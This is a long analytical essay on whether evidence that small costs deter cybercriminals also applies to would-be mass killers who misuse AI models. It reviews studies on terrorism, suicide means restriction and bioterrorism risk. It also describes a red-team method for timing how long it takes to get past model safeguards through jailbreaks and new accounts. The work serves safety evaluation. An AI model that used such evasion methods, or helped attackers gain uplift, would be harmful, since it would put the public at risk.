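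The sample of targeted attacks is small, at 453 challenges on 214 accounts, compared with 300,000 challenges for bots and about 51,000 for phishers. The fall for text messages is still far too large to be due to chance, but the fall for phone prompts is less certain because the 90% figure has a margin of error of nine percentage points.

The bots failed in large part because they couldn't complete the challenges. A program that has a password but no access to the owner's phone can't enter the code. Doerfler and colleagues suggest that targeted attackers did better because they had more sophisticated tools and more time for each victim. The time attackers spend partly reflects how much effort they are willing to make, while their tools affect what they are able to do, and the block rates don't separate the two. An attempt also counts as blocked whether the attacker gave a wrong answer, looked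 for a different challenge or left.

Phishers skipped 38% of the text-message challenges to look for another way in, while targeted attackers skipped 12%. This could mean that targeted attackers were more persistent, or just that more of them could get the code. The two groups skipped phone prompts about equally often.

Even targeted attackers eventually gave up at the login page. Those who failed had faced between one and 12 challenges before they stopped, and those who succeeded had faced between one and nine. Google's records would not cover any other methods they then tried, such as infecting the victim's computer.

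Phishers, by contrast, often didn't try to sign in to the accounts whose passwords they had stolen. Doerfler and colleagues studied 400,000 such Google accounts, all recently phished, and found new sign-ins on only about a fifth of them over roughly three months. Perhaps the thieves were waiting, or wanted the passwords for other websites. But the finding fits Herley's view that getting access is often the easy part of the job.

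Security keys stopped every phishing attempt in the data and both of the targeted attacks on accounts that had one. A security key is a small physical device that checks which website it is communicating with, so a victim can't be tricked into using it on a fake login page. Two targeted attacks are very few, but this check is a technical reason to expect keys to stop other attacks that use fake login pages. An attacker who is patient and persuasive enough to steal a text-message code would gain little from that patience against a key.

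Doerfler and colleagues sorted attackers by method, not motive, so their targeted group could contain thieves, jealous partners and government agents. The fall in protection across the three groups is good evidence that a modest defence works less well against attackers who put more skill and effort into each victim. It can't show whether belief in a cause makes someone try harder than the hope of a large payment does.

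### States and the price of exploits

An attacker who lacks the skill to find a new vulnerability can sometimes buy an exploit for one, so in principle this obstacle can be priced. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes a method that the ransomware gang CL0P has used repeatedly. The gang buys an exploit for a "zero-day" (a flaw that the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix) in a program that many large organisations use. It then steals data from as many of them as possible before anyone notices, and demands money from each.

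The exploit CL0P used in its first campaign, in early 2021, reportedly traded for a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware estimates that the campaign affected more than 100 organisations, that close to 25% of them paid, and that the gang earned tens of millions of dollars. If the exploit cost $300,000 and 25 victims paid, an average of $12,000 from each would have covered it. Even at ten times that price, the campaign would have made a lot of money.

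This qualifies the Symantec data. Mass attackers may prefer old exploits, but a gang with capital will pay for a new one when it gives them access to enough valuable victims, which is consistent with the model. Coveware thinks such campaigns are becoming less effective, but CL0P still ran a fifth in late 2025.

A higher exploit price should rule out buyers with less money or fewer worthwhile victims. Its effect on states is less clear. Each use of an exploit risks exposing the flaw, as in Schechter and Smith's model, so a government that has paid several million dollars for one has a reason to save it for a few important targets. On this reasoning, rising prices would protect most people but do little for the government's most important targets.

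Prices alone can't confirm this. They may rise because flaws have become harder to find or because more governments want them, and these two causes would affect the number of attacks differently. A broker's advertised price is also only an offer. Testing the argument would require knowing how many people each buyer attacked before and after the price rose, which governments tend to keep secret.

North Korea, the best-documented state attacker, steals for money. Chainalysis estimates that it stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, a record for the country and roughly 59% of all the cryptocurrency stolen that year (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*). This suggests that a government can profit from very large thefts where most criminals can't. But because these operations bring in so much money, we can learn little from them about how long a state would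 persist with an attack that never earned anything.

### Asking attackers when they would quit

None of these studies measures how many hours attackers will work before giving up, which a developer with an 80-hour red-team result would want to know. One much-quoted survey, the Ponemon Institute's *Flipping the Economics of Attacks* (2016), appears to measure this, and concluded that about 60% of attackers quit after 40 hours. On that basis, 80 hours of work looks like a strong deterrent.

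The survey is weak evidence for this. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, paid for it, and a finding that modest defences drive off most attackers helps its sales. The survey also had only 304 respondents. A random sample of that size would give a rough estimate, with a margin of error of about six percentage points, but this was not a random sample because nobody has a list of the world's attackers to draw from. What people say they would do after 40 hours of failure may also differ from what they do.

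Even a perfect version of the survey would often miss rare attackers. If one attacker in 1,000 were willing to keep going for months, a random sample of 304 would include none of them about 74% of the time.

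## The case that costs also hold back people who seek mass harm

A thief gives up when an attack stops being profitable. People who want to kill on a large scale don't have that reason to stop, but they can still run out of money, time, helpers or patience. The argument that safeguards also work against these people is based on those limits, so it doesn't need to assume that they think like thieves.

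### Running out of budget

Suppose a group has enough money for two years, each attempt takes four months, and each has a 10% chance of working. The group can make six attempts, which gives it a 47% chance of at least one success. A safeguard that adds two months to each attempt leaves time for only four, which lowers the chance to 34% even though the group is not deterred from trying.

In Bocchino's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, the economist Walter Enders says that terrorist groups "economize on their scarce resources" much as firms do. He and Todd Sandler found that waves of international terrorism don't last, because groups use up their weapons, funds and recruits and need quieter periods to replace them.

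Michael Levi's 2007 book *On Nuclear Terrorism* applies this thinking to the most extreme case. The Times Higher Education review *Fear the attacker but don't panic* describes his typical nuclear terrorist as "failure-averse, resource-limited" and much less capable than worst-case analysis assumes. According to Potter's *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, Levi thinks the price of nuclear material would be a major barrier to all but the richest groups. Police could add to that barrier by posing as sellers, which would make buyers less sure of getting what they paid for.

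Herley is right that no attack is free, so every attacker can make only so many attempts, but one with a large budget may succeed before reaching that limit. If the group in the example could make 60 attempts, the same safeguard would leave it with 40, and its chance of success would fall only from 99.8% to 98.5%. The argument is therefore fairly strong for a lone extremist but weak for a state, which can make many more attempts.

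Enders doubts that defending particular targets does much good. He argues, partly from studies of hijacking, that groups switch to another kind of attack when one becomes harder, and he would rather cut off their money, weapons and recruits. By this reasoning, an AI model's safeguard that denies attackers a skill is much less useful if they can get that skill elsewhere, such as from another model.

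### Ten steps

A plot to cause mass harm usually has many stages. If there are ten and each has a 90% chance of success, the plot succeeds 35% of the time. If new obstacles reduce the chance at each stage to 80%, it succeeds only 11% of the time. These small obstacles together stop more than two-thirds of the plots that would have succeeded.

Levi made this argument at an event that the Wilson Center's *Book Launch* summarises. After the IRA failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, it warned that "we only have to be lucky once", while she would have to be lucky always. Levi replied that within a single plot the terrorists need constant luck, because they have to get through every stage and the defenders have to stop them at only one. Even a small increase in the chance of failure at each stage could therefore reduce the risk substantially. Anthropic's account of biological misuse has a similar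 structure, because the non-expert it describes needs dozens of good answers over several months.

The 11% figure assumes that the steps are independent, which is unlikely. Suppose half of all groups are competent and have a 95% chance of succeeding at each step, while the other half have a 65% chance. The average is still 80%, but now about 31% of plots succeed, and competent groups carry out nearly all of the successful ones. Obstacles that stop mainly the incompetent groups would make little difference. Several steps may also depend on the same obstacle. If one jailbreak works on every question, an attacker who would otherwise have faced ten refusals has only one obstacle to overcome.

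Levi thinks people exaggerate how far competence carries over from one step to the next. He criticised the assumption that terrorists who obtain nuclear material would also master the engineering. He also dismissed worries about instructions on the internet, saying that "design is not the hard part" and that owning a car manual doesn't enable anyone to build a car in their garage. This is reasonable for manuals, but less reassuring for an AI system that can answer questions when something goes wrong.

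### Trying again

The ten-step calculation also covers only one attempt. The table shows the chance that a ten-step plot succeeds when the attacker can retry, assuming the attempts are independent.

| | 90% chance at each step | 80% chance at each step |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 35% | 11% |
| Up to four tries at the whole plot | 82% | 37% |
| Up to two tries at each step | 90% | 66% |
| Up to three tries at each step | 99% | 92% |

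Retrying a single step helps more than starting again, because the attacker keeps the progress already made. An attacker who could repeat every step without limit would always succeed eventually. The plot would take 12.5 tries on average with the extra obstacles and 11.1 without them, so obstacles that seemed to prevent two-thirds of successes would add only about an eighth to the work.

The argument therefore depends heavily on how much a failure sets the attacker back. Suppose half of all failures end the plot, because the police arrest someone or the group loses something it can't replace, and attackers can retry after the other half as often as they like. The plot then succeeds 58% of the time if each attempt at a step has a 90% chance of working, and 31% of the time if each has an 80% chance. The obstacles again prevent almost half of the successes.

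Levi, as reported by Potter, compares nuclear smuggling with cocaine smuggling. American officials estimated that cocaine leaving South America for the United States in 2004 had a 35–70% chance of arriving. Cocaine smugglers can accept those odds because they send many shipments. Someone with a single, irreplaceable supply of nuclear material might not want to risk it at similar odds.

A refusal from an AI model usually sets an attacker back very little, since they can rephrase the request a minute later. An account ban is a bigger setback, and a report to the police could end the plot. The ten-step argument is therefore much stronger for safeguards that detect attackers than for refusals alone.

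Some groups may also choose not to try again, even if they could. Potter notes that several analysts consider terrorist organisations, including al-Qaeda, tactically cautious. Their members may be willing to die, but not in an operation that is likely to fail. Potter adds that this caution may not stop a group from starting a nuclear plot, and that Levi doesn't examine terrorists' motives in much depth.

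### A small pool

Very few people are both able and willing to attempt mass murder on this scale, so stopping even a handful could matter. Suppose there are 20 such people in a decade, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. If safeguards stop ten of them, it falls to 40%.

The result depends on which people the safeguards stop. Suppose instead that 15 of the 20 people are inept and have a 1% chance of success each, while the other five have a 17% chance each. Stopping all 15 inept people would only reduce the chance that at least one person succeeds from 66% to 61%.

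Graham Allison, in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, argues that a nuclear attack would be so terrible that we should respond in much the same way whether its likelihood is 1% or 20%. This is a good reason to take a 1% risk seriously, but reducing the likelihood from 20% to 1% would still be well worth doing, because it would prevent 95% of the expected deaths.

### What happened when Britain changed its gas

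These calculations don't measure how people respond to obstacles. The best evidence that removing an easy opportunity can stop strongly motivated people comes from research on suicide, where profit is not a motive.

Gas supplied to British homes used to contain carbon monoxide, which is poisonous. In 1963, domestic gas accounted for 40% of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers gradually removed the carbon monoxide, and by 1975 there were almost no suicides by this method. Over the same period, annual suicides fell 35%, from 5,714 to 3,693, while suicides increased in most other European countries. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, concluded that removing opportunities can prevent even deeply motivated acts without people switching to another method.

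The case for cause and effect is fairly strong. In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the gas's carbon monoxide content fell, and argued that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could explain the decline.

The claim "without displacement" is harder to defend. Lester's figures in *Controlling Crime Facilitators* cover a longer period, from 1958 to 1977, when annual gas suicides fell from 2,637 to eight and suicides by all other methods rose from 2,661 to 3,936. If all the additional deaths were due to switching, they offset about 48% of the fall in gas suicides. The same calculation for 1963 to 1975 gives only about 12%.

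The two figures differ because most of the rise in other methods came before 1963. Between 1958 and 1963, annual suicides by other methods rose by roughly 750 while gas suicides fell by only about 350, so switching can explain less than half of that rise. True displacement was therefore probably well below 48%. Some did occur, since Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, in *Method Availability and the Prevention of Suicide*, found that a rise in fatal overdoses among women and younger men partly offset the fall in gas suicides in those groups.

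### Did other countries see the same thing?

In *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021) reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries. Gas suicides fell wherever the data allowed a comparison, but total suicides did not always fall. In the Netherlands, gas suicides almost disappeared while the overall suicide rate rose by 31%. Lester reports Clarke and Mayhew's explanation that suicide was already increasing there, which hid the benefit. His own regression on the Dutch data found evidence of displacement to other methods. A similar analysis for Scotland found no apparent displacement.

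Lim and colleagues studied 29 restrictions on gas, pesticides and medicines. Suicides by the restricted method fell by a median of 1.18 per 100,000 people, and the median change in suicides by other methods was close to zero. They also tested whether larger falls came with larger rises in suicides by other methods. The slope was −0.06, where −1 would mean full replacement, and they concluded that there was no evidence of substitution.

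This test is weaker than it looks. The printed equation predicts the change in the restricted method from the change in other methods, which is the wrong way round for measuring replacement. Changes in other methods were about two and a half times as spread out as changes in the restricted method, so reversing the regression would give a slope of roughly −0.35, with a margin of error wide enough to include both full replacement and none.

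Newer evidence still mostly supports restricting access to means of suicide. Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, examined 20 systematic reviews, 12 of which they rated critically low in quality. In the better studies of bans on highly hazardous pesticides, overall suicide rates fell by 7% to 45%. In Sri Lanka, according to *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, some people switched methods, but too few to cancel out much of the benefit. Bans worked better than requiring buyers to hold a licence, and an AI safeguard that a persistent user can get round is more like a licence.

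A barrier at a well-known suicide site is closer to a modest obstacle, at least for the person who meets it, because other places and methods remain available. *Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Net Inspires New Federal Barrier Bill* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that roughly 30 people a year died by suicide at the bridge before it had a net, and that four did in 2025. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of such measures and found that suicides at the restricted sites fell by 91%, with no clear increase elsewhere.

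Too and colleagues found no measurable change in total suicides, but this isn't strong evidence of displacement. In Australia, well-known sites account for only about 1% of suicides, so even a perfect barrier with no displacement would hardly affect the national total.

### Short crises and long plots

The biggest problem with applying this evidence to mass attacks is that the intent to commit one probably lasts longer than a suicidal crisis. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* describes suicidal crises as usually short, so an obstacle can save someone's life by delaying an attempt until the crisis passes. Suicidal thoughts may begin only minutes before an attempt, according to research cited in *The meaning of being suicidal*. Someone who has spent a year planning a mass attack will probably still want to carry it out after a week's delay.

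Not all suicides are impulsive, however. In *Factors prompting and deterring suicides on the roads*, fewer than half (44%) of survey participants who had attempted suicide on the roads described the attempt as impulsive or opportunistic. Three of the seven people interviewed had lived with suicidal thoughts for many years. This makes the two cases more alike, but it doesn't show that obstacles work on people whose intention lasts.

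Clarke and Mayhew, whom Lester quotes, replied more generally that if opportunity affects whether people kill themselves, it should also affect crime, "most of which seems less deeply motivated". This argument is persuasive for car theft but much less so for mass murder, because the people who attempt mass murder may be more committed than almost any other criminals.

A better reply is that a long plot gives people more time to lose heart, fall out with each other or talk to the police, so delay could help even if no single crisis passes. This seems plausible, but the suicide research doesn't test it. Displacement can also save lives when the second choice is less deadly. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* makes this point about people who switch to a method they are more likely to survive. Similarly, an extremist who gives up on a biological weapon and uses a simpler one, which most terrorists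 seem to prefer anyway, may still kill people, but probably far fewer.

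## The case that the cybercrime finding does not carry over

The objection is that research on thieves can't show how soon terrorists run out of money, helpers and patience, even if they eventually do. Four arguments support it. They concern the attacker's motive, the value the attacker places on success, the people in the data, and the difference between counting attackers and counting harm. Three of them are strong in their strict forms, but the argument about value holds only in a more modest form.

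### Harm doesn't have to pay

Herley argues that much of ordinary users' safety comes from thieves' difficulty in finding good victims and turning access into money. Someone who wants to kill people doesn't need to make money from the attack, because the deaths are the goal. Finding victims is also much easier for an attacker who will accept anyone, because he doesn't have to look for signs that a particular person is worth attacking.

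People who seek mass harm still face the problem of access, because they have to obtain a working weapon. That may well be harder than anything a thief has to do, so the argument from motive doesn't show that they will succeed, or even that they will persist. But it does show that we can't infer how persistent they will be from how thieves behave. The phishers in Google's data often didn't use the passwords they had stolen, perhaps because they saw little money in the accounts. That tells us almost nothing about what someone with no interest in money would do.

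The argument applies fully only to people whose goal is the killing itself. It is weaker for groups that kill as a means to something else, such as concessions from a government, because they still have to turn an attack into what they want, and an attack that horrifies their own supporters may set them back.

### Wanting something without limit

Herley's profit condition cannot rule out any attack if the gain is infinite. He writes that the finiteness of gain "needs no demonstration", which is reasonable for bank accounts. But a person who believes that mass death would fulfil a prophecy or save the planet might put no limit on its value. The model's exception for infinite gain would then apply, and no finite cost would deter the attacker.

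It's doubtful that anyone acts as if mass death had infinite value. Someone who did would have no reason to prefer a good plan to one that was almost certain to fail, because a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite gain has the same expected value as a 90% chance: both are infinite. Real groups seem to care whether their plans will work, as Potter's remarks on al-Qaeda's caution suggest. And however much a group wanted mass death, it would still need money for equipment.

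The argument holds even if the attacker places only a finite value on success. Suppose a safeguard adds 80 hours of work, which an attacker values at $50 an hour, and leaves a one-in-1,000 chance of success. Ignoring other costs, the attempt is still worthwhile for anyone who values success at more than $4 million. That is a lot for a fraudster to gain from one successful attempt, but probably not an unusually high value for someone willing to die for a cause. Such a person might therefore go ahead despite a modest deterrent, though a large enough cost could still stop them.

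### Defending against every attack

By the early 1980s, computer scientists were designing systems to withstand attackers who never give up. *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) studies the sequences of messages two people exchange to share a secret over a network. The paper assumes a saboteur who can intercept any message, is also a legitimate user of the network, and "tries everything he can" to discover the secret.

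One of Dolev and Yao's examples shows why they were so cautious. Alice encrypts a secret so that only Bob can read it, and sends it with her name outside the encrypted part. Bob acknowledges it by encrypting the secret for the named sender and sending it back. A saboteur can intercept Alice's message, replace her name with his own and forward it to Bob, who then encrypts the secret for the saboteur. Putting Alice's name inside the encrypted part prevents this, and Dolev and Yao proved the new version secure under their assumptions. But if Alice and Bob then add another layer of encryption, which looks harmless, a saboteur can break the protocol again.

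Flaws like these are hard to see and easy to exploit, so it makes sense to demand a proof that covers everything an attacker could do. *Blueprint for a Science of Cybersecurity* (Schneider, 2011) opens with the general form of this demand, that a secure system "must defend against all possible attacks", including ones the defender doesn't know about. By this standard, an AI developer whose safeguards take 80 hours to evade has failed, because somebody might spend that long.

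Herley mainly objects that the standard gives no guidance on trade-offs. If only a complete defence counts, a partial one is worth nothing, and the developer has no reason to prefer an 80-hour obstacle to a ten-minute one. Herley also argues in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* that a break-in can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can establish that it is secure. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that some extra measure is necessary, so the list of necessary measures keeps growing, with no systematic way to rank them.

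These are good objections to using the standard to set a budget, but they don't show that a would-be mass murderer will give up after 80 hours. Defending against everything may be impractical even if some attackers will try everything.

The tradition is also less absolute than its slogans suggest. Dolev and Yao's saboteur never gives up, but he can't break the encryption itself. Allodi and colleagues point out that later versions of this attacker vary in power and speed but still exploit whatever they can. Schneider goes on to say that security doesn't require perfection, and he hopes for laws stating which class of defences works against which class of attacks. In an earlier draft of a textbook, Schneider (2007) tells designers to decide first which attackers they face, and then concentrate on the flaws those attackers could exploit.

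The same draft warns that "attacker motivation or passion can substitute for funding". This is plausible when the obstacle is work, since a fanatic may do for free what a criminal would have to pay someone to do, but less so when the obstacle is an expensive machine.

Planning for the worst attacker sometimes takes no more work than planning for a weaker one. Syverson, Meadows and Cervesato show in *Dolev-Yao is no better than Machiavelli* that an apparently weaker adversary can carry out every attack on common cryptographic protocols that the Dolev-Yao adversary can. A designer who plans for the weaker adversary therefore has to block the same attacks. The situation would be similar for an AI model if a single published jailbreak defeated all its safeguards, because impatient attackers could use it as easily as patient ones.

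For AI developers, it seems most useful to assume an attacker with unlimited determination but limited ability. A developer can ask whether a novice who never gave up would eventually succeed. If not, the safety case doesn't depend on deterrence, so the developer doesn't need to know how quickly cybercriminals give up.

### Too rare to appear in the data

Nobody has a large dataset of people who tried to cause mass death by any means, including AI. Allodi and colleagues' records contain few attacks even by the specialised groups that choose valuable targets, and people who want to kill thousands are presumably much rarer than those groups.

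In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimates the risk that one person or a very small group will start an epidemic with an engineered virus. He guesses that, of the people with doctorates in laboratory biology who could make such a virus, about 0.3 in a million would try in any given year. Roughly 150,000 people worldwide have these doctorates. Even if all of them could make the virus, we would expect about one attempt every 22 years.

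Studying many ordinary criminals can't rule out people who seek mass harm. If researchers studied a random sample of 10,000 people who misuse computers and found nobody like this, they could be 95% confident only that such people make up less than about three in 10,000. Among a million people who misuse an AI model, that rate would still allow for 300. The developer wants to know what makes those people stop, and a sample that includes none of them has no information about that.

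The best reply is that we can sometimes learn about large events from small ones. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) found that the death tolls of the deadlier terrorist attacks since 1968 roughly follow a power law, so attacks become rarer by about the same factor each time the death toll doubles. They estimate that attacks that kill at least 100 people are about 2.6 times as common as attacks that kill at least 200. They see no statistical reason to treat the largest attacks as a separate kind of event.

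In *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, removed the attack on New York of 11 September 2001, and fitted several curves to the more severe attacks that remained. They used those curves to estimate the probability of at least one attack as large as the one they had removed. The estimates ranged from 11% to 35%, even though the New York attack killed 2,749 people and the next largest killed about 500. So an analyst with no example of an attack on that scale could still have seen that one was fairly likely.

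This is a good answer to the claim that rare events can't be studied, but it doesn't support the inference from cybercrime. Clauset and Woodard extrapolate from small terrorist attacks to large ones, whereas the inference from cybercrime goes from theft to mass murder. Death tolls also don't show how attackers respond to cost, because the database contains only attacks that happened and leaves out everyone who was deterred.

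Even for terrorism, the method works only if the future resembles the past. Clauset and Woodard's forecasts for 2012 to 2021 ranged from a 4% to a 94% chance of another attack on that scale, depending on which curve they used and how many attacks they assumed. They list technology among the things likely to change the pattern, and an AI system that gave many more people the necessary skills would be such a change.

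### The people who would do it if it were easy

The rarity of these people is less reassuring if more people become able to act on such a wish. Bostrom makes this a central point of *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 philosophy paper. He imagines that physics had turned out differently, and that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, metal and a battery. He thinks many cities would be destroyed, because in a large enough population a few people would do it out of hatred, revenge or delusion, as part of an extortion plot, or just to see what would happen.

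Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. If one person in a million belongs to this group, and willingness to destroy civilisation is unrelated to the ability to do it, the danger depends very heavily on how many people have that ability.

| People able to do it | Expected number willing | Chance that at least one is willing |
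|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | more than 99.99% |

An ability need not be very widespread to lead to catastrophe if a single success does enough harm. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people need a year to make a weapon. If the weapon is one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a disease that can kill billions from a single release, he expects civilisation to last only a few years, because only one such team has to succeed.

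Bostrom considers it an open question whether any technology this dangerous remains to be discovered, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none does. He doesn't estimate the size of the residual. If it were one in a billion instead of one in a million, the chance in the third row of the table would fall from 63% to 0.1%.

His list of motives partly supports the other side. An extortionist wants money, and someone who would destroy a city in an afternoon to see what happened might not spend a year on it. A modest obstacle could deter both of them, even if it did not deter someone who wants revenge on humanity. In his model, Righetti similarly assumes that if AI made the work much easier, the share of capable people who try would double among people with bachelor's degrees in science or technology and among the other people he counts, but stay the same among those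 with doctorates in laboratory biology.

Bostrom's argument is therefore a strong warning against making mass killing easy. It is weaker as an argument that obstacles don't work, because obstacles would stop some of the people he worries about. But even a very small number of people who persist despite obstacles could cause a catastrophe, and the cybercrime data gives no reason to think that no such people exist.

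### Ninety-nine attackers and one

Suppose 100 people try to misuse an AI model. Ninety-nine of them would each cause one unit of harm, and the last would cause 1,000. A safeguard that stopped the 99 would stop 99% of the attackers but prevent only 9% of the harm. Stopping just the last person would prevent the other 91%.

These numbers are invented, but real attacks also vary widely in how many people they kill. The database that Clauset, Young and Gleditsch used had 9,101 deadly attacks, with an average of 4.35 deaths each, or about 39,600 deaths in total. The attack on New York alone caused 2,749 of those deaths, or about 7%.

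Deaths may be distributed even more unequally across chemical and biological attacks. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites estimates that an attack with ten times as many deaths is about a third as likely. For every 1,000 attacks that killed ten people each (10,000 deaths in total), we would expect about 320 that killed 100 each (32,000 deaths) and 100 that killed 1,000 each (100,000 deaths). The paper calls its extrapolation from this pattern naive, and there have been few such attacks to estimate the pattern from. But if it is even roughly right, we can infer very little about the number of deaths from the number of attacks.

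The cybercrime finding is also about how many attackers give up, and most do. For fraud, it hardly matters that some continue, because losing a few thousand more dollars to them is not a disaster.

### What if the dangerous one is incompetent?

The calculation assumes that all 100 people would succeed if nobody stopped them. Perhaps the one who wants to cause 1,000 units of harm has only a 1% chance of succeeding. That person's expected harm is then ten units, and a safeguard that stops the other 99 prevents 91% of the expected total. If the chance were about 10%, the most dangerous person would account for about half of the expected harm.

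This is the most serious reply to the argument from harm. Its strength depends on the evidence about what has made past groups fail, and it is much stronger for some attackers than for others. *Who Should We Fear More* models a biological attack as a chain of steps, with many weak actors and a few powerful ones. A powerful actor is the likely culprit when the chain is long, but weak actors can quickly become the likelier source when it is short.

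Suppose 100 weak actors each have a 50% chance of completing any one step of an attack, one powerful actor has a 95% chance, and every step must succeed. If the attack takes ten steps, the powerful actor has a 60% chance of success, while the weak actors together can expect about 0.1 successes. If it takes only three, the powerful actor's chance rises to 86%, but the weak actors can expect more than 12 successes. Incompetence therefore protects us from the weak actors only while an attack takes many steps, and even then we have little protection from the powerful one. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who complain that AI companies concentrate on the lone terrorist with a virus and pay too little attention to states and terrorist groups.

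Expected harm can also be high when the chance of success is low. Righetti's central estimate is that, without further help from AI, the chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic is 0.15% a year, or about 2,000 expected deaths a year. He estimates that these figures would rise to 1.0% and 14,000 if AI systems could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody added further safeguards. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed his work and gave broadly similar estimates. These estimates rely heavily on judgement, and Righetti's 90% range for the 2,000 figure runs from 146 to 35,000 deaths.

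Even if the incompetence reply is right, it is about inability, while the cybercrime finding is mainly about deterrence. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because the technology was out of reach, and that many people would be motivated to use it if it were widely available. The post offers this as an opinion, and we can't tell from rarity alone whether people lacked the means or the desire. But if it is correct, thieves' readiness to give up is no reason to expect the same of these people once an AI system can supply the means they lack.

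## The case for claims limited to named classes of attacker

A lone extremist with little money can make only a few attempts, so a safeguard that adds months of work may well stop him. A state can fund the extra work. A developer can still claim that its safeguards work, as long as the claim names the attackers it covers. Evidence could support or undermine a claim such as "Our safeguards keep the risk from inexperienced individuals with under $30,000 below this level." But "Our safeguards prevent catastrophic misuse" applies to everyone from a teenager to a government, and no single body of evidence covers them all.

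Novices are the obvious class to start with, because a developer can test its safeguards on people more skilled than novices. If hired experts need weeks to get past the safeguards, novices will probably need longer. The same test doesn't work for a state, because no developer can hire a team it knows is better than a state's.

The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues makes a detailed claim of this kind about novice actors. They count something as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it, and they assume that nobody could succeed in less time.

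### Measuring the obstacle

Experts on the relevant harm first write a set of requests that a novice trying to cause it would need an AI system to answer. The red team then tries to get those answers from a model with its safeguards on. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model's answer would be without safeguards). Each red teamer's results form a curve relating hours spent evading safeguards to the number of requests answered.

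The rules favour the red team. Its members can start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker needs the answers in a particular order. They can search the internet for jailbreaks, or buy them with as much money as a novice would have. The developer hires them for their skill, pays them a bonus for succeeding, and ensures that none of them owns shares in the company. All this should make the measured times too short, so the developer overestimates the risk from any one novice.

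A red team that kept losing its accounts to bans would spend much of the test opening new ones. The developer therefore leaves the accounts open, tells red teamers when it would have banned them, and adds time to their scores for each ban. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If that takes three days, the developer adds 15 days to the score of a red teamer who would have lost five accounts. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that a red team can't try.

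After a model is released, far more people look for jailbreaks and share them. A red team more skilled than the average novice can still miss a jailbreak that one of 100,000 users finds by luck.

### From hours to expected harm

To turn the red team's curves into a level of risk, Clymer and colleagues use the formula

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

with the integral taken over all values of t from zero upwards. The symbols are as follows:

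- R is the expected harm per year, measured in deaths, for example.
- a is the expected number of attempts per year.
- D is the average harm that a successful attempt causes.
- t is the time a novice puts into an attempt.
- p(t) is the chance that a novice who puts in that much time succeeds.
- f(t) is the distribution of willingness to pay, which describes how common it is for novices to stop after each length of time.

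The integral is just the average chance of success, taking into account that some novices stop sooner than others. The developer works out R for a world without the AI system, for the system without safeguards, and for the system with them. Only p(t) changes between the three. The uplift from the protected system is

U = R(with safeguards) − R(no AI system)

The red team's results enter through a second equation, which shifts the chance of success to a later time:

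p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre and p_post are the chances of success without and with safeguards, r is the number of requests the novice has had answered, Q is the number of requests a novice makes per unit of time when unimpeded, and E(r) is the total time spent evading the safeguards for r requests. The novice reaches request number r at time r/Q without safeguards and at time r/Q + E(r) with them, and has the same chance of success at that point in both cases.

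Suppose a novice asks one question a day, or about 120 questions in four months. If getting past the safeguards takes two extra days per question, the added time, E(120), is 240 days, or about eight months. The novice then needs 12 months to reach the chance of success they would otherwise have had after four.

The printed formula for the world without the AI system appears to be wrong, because it uses p_pre, the curve for people who have the system without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues define a curve for people who have no AI system, p_none, but never use it. As printed, their equations compare the system with safeguards to the system without them, so any safeguard that slowed attackers down would make the uplift zero or negative. Using p_none fixes this and matches their description in words.

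### Ten novices and one team

Suppose, to illustrate the model with invented numbers, that ten novices make an attempt each year. Six stop after one month, three after three months and one after 12 months. Without safeguards, the chance of success is zero up to one month, 1% at three months, 5% at 12 months and 10% at 36 months, rising in a straight line between those points. The safeguards make all work take three times as long. One better-funded team, willing to spend 36 months, also makes an attempt each year. For simplicity, its chance of success is the same as that of a novice who spends the same time.

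| Attackers per year | Expected harm without safeguards | Expected harm with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Six novices who stop after 1 month | 0 | 0 |
| Three novices who stop after 3 months | 0.03D | 0 |
| One novice who stops after 12 months | 0.05D | 0.0144D |
| All ten novices | 0.08D | 0.0144D |
| One team that stops after 36 months | 0.10D | 0.05D |

With safeguards, the novice who works for 12 months makes only as much progress as they would in four months without safeguards, which gives them a 1.44% chance of success. The team makes as much progress as it would in 12 months without safeguards, which gives it a 5% chance.

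The safeguards reduce the risk from novices by 82% but the risk from the team by only half, so the team's share of the total risk rises from 56% to 78%. A developer could truthfully report the 82% reduction for novices without mentioning the team, which accounts for most of the remaining risk.

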